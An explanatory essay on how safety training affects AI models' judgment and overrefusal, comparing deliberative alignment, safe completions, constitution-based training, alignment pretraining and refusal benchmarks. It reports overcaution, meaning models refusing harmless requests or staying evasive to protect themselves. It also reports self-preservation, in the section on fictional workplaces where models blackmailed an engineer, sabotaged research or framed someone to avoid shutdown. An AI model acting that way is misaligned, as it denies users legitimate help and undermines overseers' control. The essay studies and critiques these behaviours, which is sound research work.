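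OpenAI reports that o1 refused disguised harmful requests more reliably than earlier models and was also more willing to answer harmless ones, including those in XSTest. But o1 was a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety training. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), a small outside test, found that o1-preview avoided unsafe answers on 17 of 20 prompts and GPT-4o on 13. o1-preview overrefused on two prompts and GPT-4o on none. Two prompts are too few to contradict OpenAI's result, but they are a reason not to assume that reasoning about a policy eliminates overrefusal.

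The effect on general ability seems to depend on which model writes the reasoning. In OpenAI's version, the model learns from its own text. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, instead used LoRA to fine-tune six small chat models on safety reasoning written by several larger and smaller reasoning models. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B's scores on school mathematics and a sample of MMLU fell by 48% to 57%. Training on reasons is therefore not enough by itself to protect a model's abilities. But because Qwen2.5-14B had to write out its answers, its scores may have fallen because it picked up the smaller model's poor reasoning, not because it lost the facts.

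Pathmanathan and Huang also sampled eight replies to each harmful request. On many requests where a single reply had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe replies tended to resemble what the model would have produced before safety training, so the researchers picked the reply in each set whose internal representation was least like the original model's. This lowered the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but also lowered scores by 8% in mathematics and 11% on MMLU. Choosing among replies doesn't change the weights, so a safety method can reduce measured knowledge without erasing any, just by favouring replies unlike the original model's.

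Another variant tries to reduce the rigidity of long rule lists. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) trains models to reason from example cases as well as rules, and reports that this reduces overrefusal while preserving general usefulness.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI researchers later criticized how o3, a successor of o1, decided when to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two versions of a question about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. Both asked what current, battery, wire length and circuit resistance would work. The model fully answered the first version, which was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

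The model's recorded reasoning identifies pyrotechnics in both cases. Its knowledge of the subject was the same, both versions requested the same information, and neither mentioned a purpose. Only the wording changed, so this is a fairly clear case in which a model trained to reason about its policy did not use its knowledge.

Yuan and colleagues propose judging the answer instead of the request, a method they call safe completion. They used it to train GPT-5. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply earns the reward

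r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply can earn its helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering something else of use. These invented values show what the formula favours:

| Request | Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Fireworks | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Fireworks | Safety standards and where to find the data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
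| Killing a Python process | Full instructions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Killing a Python process | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The method should reduce overrefusal because the chat model loses nearly all of its reward when it refuses a harmless request, as the last two rows show. That reduction depends on the reward model's judgment. If the reward model gave instructions for killing a process a safety score of 0, training would teach the chat model to refuse, however much knowledge of computers both models had.

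To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on the rest. Among safe replies, which were scored for helpfulness from 1 to 4, its scores were slightly higher on harmless and ambiguous prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

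The large gain on malicious prompts is weak evidence of better judgment. A bare refusal scores 1 on this scale and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point by adding advice. The small gain on harmless prompts is the relevant one, but it doesn't separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of better answers.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. In a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point without reducing safety. The researchers give no separate result for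 the harmless prompts.

OpenAI had also loosened its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, models refused requests that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new policy is based on whether the reply would make harm materially easier, and allows, for example, a broad overview of how car thieves work. A model trained under the new policy would refuse less even if its judgment had not improved. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 showed larger gains, but those models differ in even more ways, including their pretraining.

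A test that counts only outright refusals would miss the excessive caution in GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question. The reply withheld every number, recommended fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template for the user to fill in. It would help a licensed technician less than o3's full answer, but it could still score 3 out of 4 for helpfulness.

### What a narrow rule might teach a model

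Anthropic has a different explanation of why narrow training leads to poor judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists harmful values, limited knowledge and a lack of the wisdom to apply values and knowledge as separate causes of bad behaviour. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, though it concedes that rules are predictable, easy to check and harder for a user to argue a model out of. It keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as help with a biological attack.

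One of their reasons is that training on a rule could change how the model behaves elsewhere. Suppose developers train Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. Askell and colleagues worry that Claude could conclude, "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the user's needs. A model with that idea of itself could become evasive about medicine, law or anything else where a mistake might attract blame.

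This explanation differs from knowledge loss because such a model would still know what helps a grieving person. It would answer plain questions about grief correctly but still give poor advice. The explanations also predict different patterns of errors. If the training erased facts, errors should cluster around the missing facts. If the model reacts to words, as the similarity account of overrefusal suggests, errors should cluster around requests that resemble the training prompts. If the model learned a lesson about its own character, its caution could spread to requests that share neither facts nor wording with the training data.

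Askell and colleagues present the argument as Anthropic's current understanding and give no experiment to support it. Some earlier results are consistent with it. Anthropic's early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, and the model that López-Ávila and colleagues trained to refuse political manipulation also began refusing harmful requests unrelated to politics. But these results could also arise because a stock reply that works on every training prompt is easy to learn. Kim and Kim found that opening every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" made models refuse more harmless prompts, even though that phrase seems unlikely to teach a lesson about self-protection.

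A proper test would train one copy of a model on the rule alone and another on the same recommendations with reasons and sensible exceptions. Researchers would then ask both copies for advice on unrelated subjects and test them on the facts behind that advice. If only the first copy gave evasive advice, but both knew the facts equally well, the result would support the constitution's argument.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

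Anthropic has compared training on conduct with training on reasons, though for a different kind of misbehaviour. In an earlier study, it placed models in fictional workplaces as agents that could read and send email, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to behave this way. They measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates.

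They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept only transcripts in which the model behaved well. To improve on this dataset, they gave the model extra instructions when it wrote the transcripts, such as to think carefully about its role and to be open about its uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training, much as OpenAI deletes its policy. In the new transcripts, the model behaved the same way but discussed the ethics of the situation more. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the model. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asked for advice, and the model gave a considered answer.

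| Training data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text. (The post's introduction says that advice training reduced misbehaviour to zero, but its detailed results imply about 1%.)

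Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not improve results on held-out audits, in which an automated system looks for many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of this audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test can be risky because it removes the visible misbehaviour and makes the remaining problem harder to detect. A developer who trained a model on XSTest's prompts until it stopped refusing them could be misled in the same way.

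The result also counts partly against the constitution's warning that narrow training has broad effects. Training on narrow examples of good conduct didn't improve the model's behaviour elsewhere or, as far as the reported results show, make it worse. Perhaps such training has broader effects when the examples conflict with what would help the user, as with compulsory referrals to professionals, but this experiment didn't include any examples of that kind.

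It isn't certain that the reasons made the advice data work. Claude wrote each answer with an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote it after being given the relevant section. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no training. The unrewritten answers were also advice about ethical problems and presumably gave reasons. The quality of the reasons, or how closely the advice followed the constitution, must therefore have mattered a great deal. The advice was also closer to the test than its format suggests, because both concern breaking norms and evading oversight.

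Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data came from ordinary chats without tools. As an agent with an email account, the model fell back on habits from pretraining, where many stories about AI end badly. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When the safety exercises included tools, even ones useless for the task, later training reduced misbehaviour faster. On this account, narrow safety training leaves the model's knowledge intact but gives it no practice in applying that knowledge to a new setting.

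One experiment in the same work tested models' knowledge, though only of the constitution. The researchers trained some models on documents about Claude's character and others on the same content written as a user's questions and the assistant's answers. Models trained on documents recalled the content better and invented less. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models already learn facts from documents during pretraining, whereas chats in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may also teach them that the assistant makes things up. If safety training did erase facts that a model needs, documents might therefore restore them better than more question-and-answer pairs would.

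Training on a large set of such documents and on stories about well-behaved AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less. But later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving answers to open-ended questions about values, so knowing the document and acting on it are at least partly separate.

None of these measurements shows how the training affected a model's general knowledge or its handling of harmless requests. A model that refrains from blackmail can still refuse a harmless request, such as one asking how to kill a computer process.

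### Good examples during pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* applies the same idea earlier, during pretraining, and does measure general ability. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

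Each model had to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one. An ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the added documents chose it 9% of the time. The documents covered the same situations as these questions, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions with no matching documents. After both models had the same chat training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the first set of questions were still 34% and 9%. The documents contained both reasons and good examples, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

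The researchers tried adding the documents throughout pretraining, only in roughly its last tenth, or in a short extra stage at the end. The table gives scores after chat training.

| Documents about well-behaved AI | MMLU | PIQA | PopQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 66 | 11 | 49 |
| Throughout | 51 | 55 | 10 | 45 |
| In the last tenth | 47 | 58 | 11 | 47 |
| In an extra stage | 47 | 63 | 10 | 47 |

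The average score fell by two to four points, which the researchers consider minimal, but some individual tests fell further. On PIQA, the two-option test of everyday know-how, guessing scores 50. The ordinary model scored 66, and the model with documents throughout scored 55. MMLU scores fell by six points in two of the three versions, although the researchers describe them as largely consistent. Recall of short facts on PopQA hardly changed, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

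These losses may not be real, but if they are, they are the kind that could harm judgment. Pretraining is expensive, so the researchers ran each version only once and can't say how much scores vary by chance. They also point out that the developers of their main text collection had tuned it on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores. And this was pretraining on a small amount of unusual text, which is very different from fine-tuning on refusals. Even so, general knowledge scores fell with this method, and it is one of the few methods for teaching models reasons for good conduct, at OpenAI or elsewhere, for which such scores have been published.

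### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Overrefusal is now so rare on older tests that it is hard to measure. Stanford's record of results for 81 models lists XSTest, the test by Röttger and colleagues, as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Most developers have solved the problem of models refusing harmless requests like "How do I kill a Python process?", or are at least familiar with it.

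Some models still refuse harmless questions in dangerous fields. *RefusalBench* tested 19 leading models on identical prompts about biological research in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three of the models failed a set of 15 prompts that any model should refuse, so a low refusal rate isn't good in itself. Among the nine that reliably refused dangerous prompts, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless ones and Kimi K2.6 refused 91%.

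The benchmark scores each model by subtracting the second rate from the first:

J = (share of dangerous prompts refused) − (share of harmless prompts refused)

Each of the nine models refused at least 95% of the dangerous prompts, so J must lie between 0.92 and 0.97 for Grok and between 0.04 and 0.09 for Kimi. Kimi refused both kinds of prompt at similar rates. Its low score doesn't establish that it knows less biology, because a model that refused the whole subject would score the same as one that couldn't tell the prompts apart.

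Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader index on December 1. It combines five tests, covers 56 models, and pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. The index doesn't directly show how often a model overrefuses, because it averages how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusing harmful requests. If those refusals counted for two thirds of the score, a model that refuses 96% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 84. A model that refuses 81% and answers 90% would get the same score, although it overrefuses only a quarter as often.

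The index also concentrates on harms that nearly everyone condemns, which makes its scores easier to defend. But the index leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, including many of the borderline cases where losing that judgment would matter most.

### Blocks by outside filters

A refusal that reaches the user may not come from the chat model. Many companies run separate classifiers that inspect requests and replies and can block them or pass them to another model. A block by one of these classifiers is not evidence about what the chat model knows.

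Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organizations. The two previous versions were set up the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those versions says that Fable 5.1's classifiers would continue to block some harmless or borderline uses as a precaution. They produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than Claude Opus 5's.

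These filters can make a model look as if it has lost ability. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, recounts that users complained in July 2026 that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 later scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap in a footnote to cybersecurity safeguards, which had intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Since the two models' weights were identical, lost knowledge cannot explain any of the gap.

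Filters also complicate comparisons between companies. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the companies' own services, with any filters in place, but runs open models without filters. In *RefusalBench*, the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for others, with a wide margin of error. *RefusalBench* attributes this to the access route rather than the models' weights, because 99.8% of the refusals had the same recorded reason and seemed to follow a few fixed templates. This evidence is suggestive, but a model trained on stock refusals would also repeat them. Running the same harmless biology prompts through Fable and Mythos would be more informative, because any difference has to come from the safeguards around the model.
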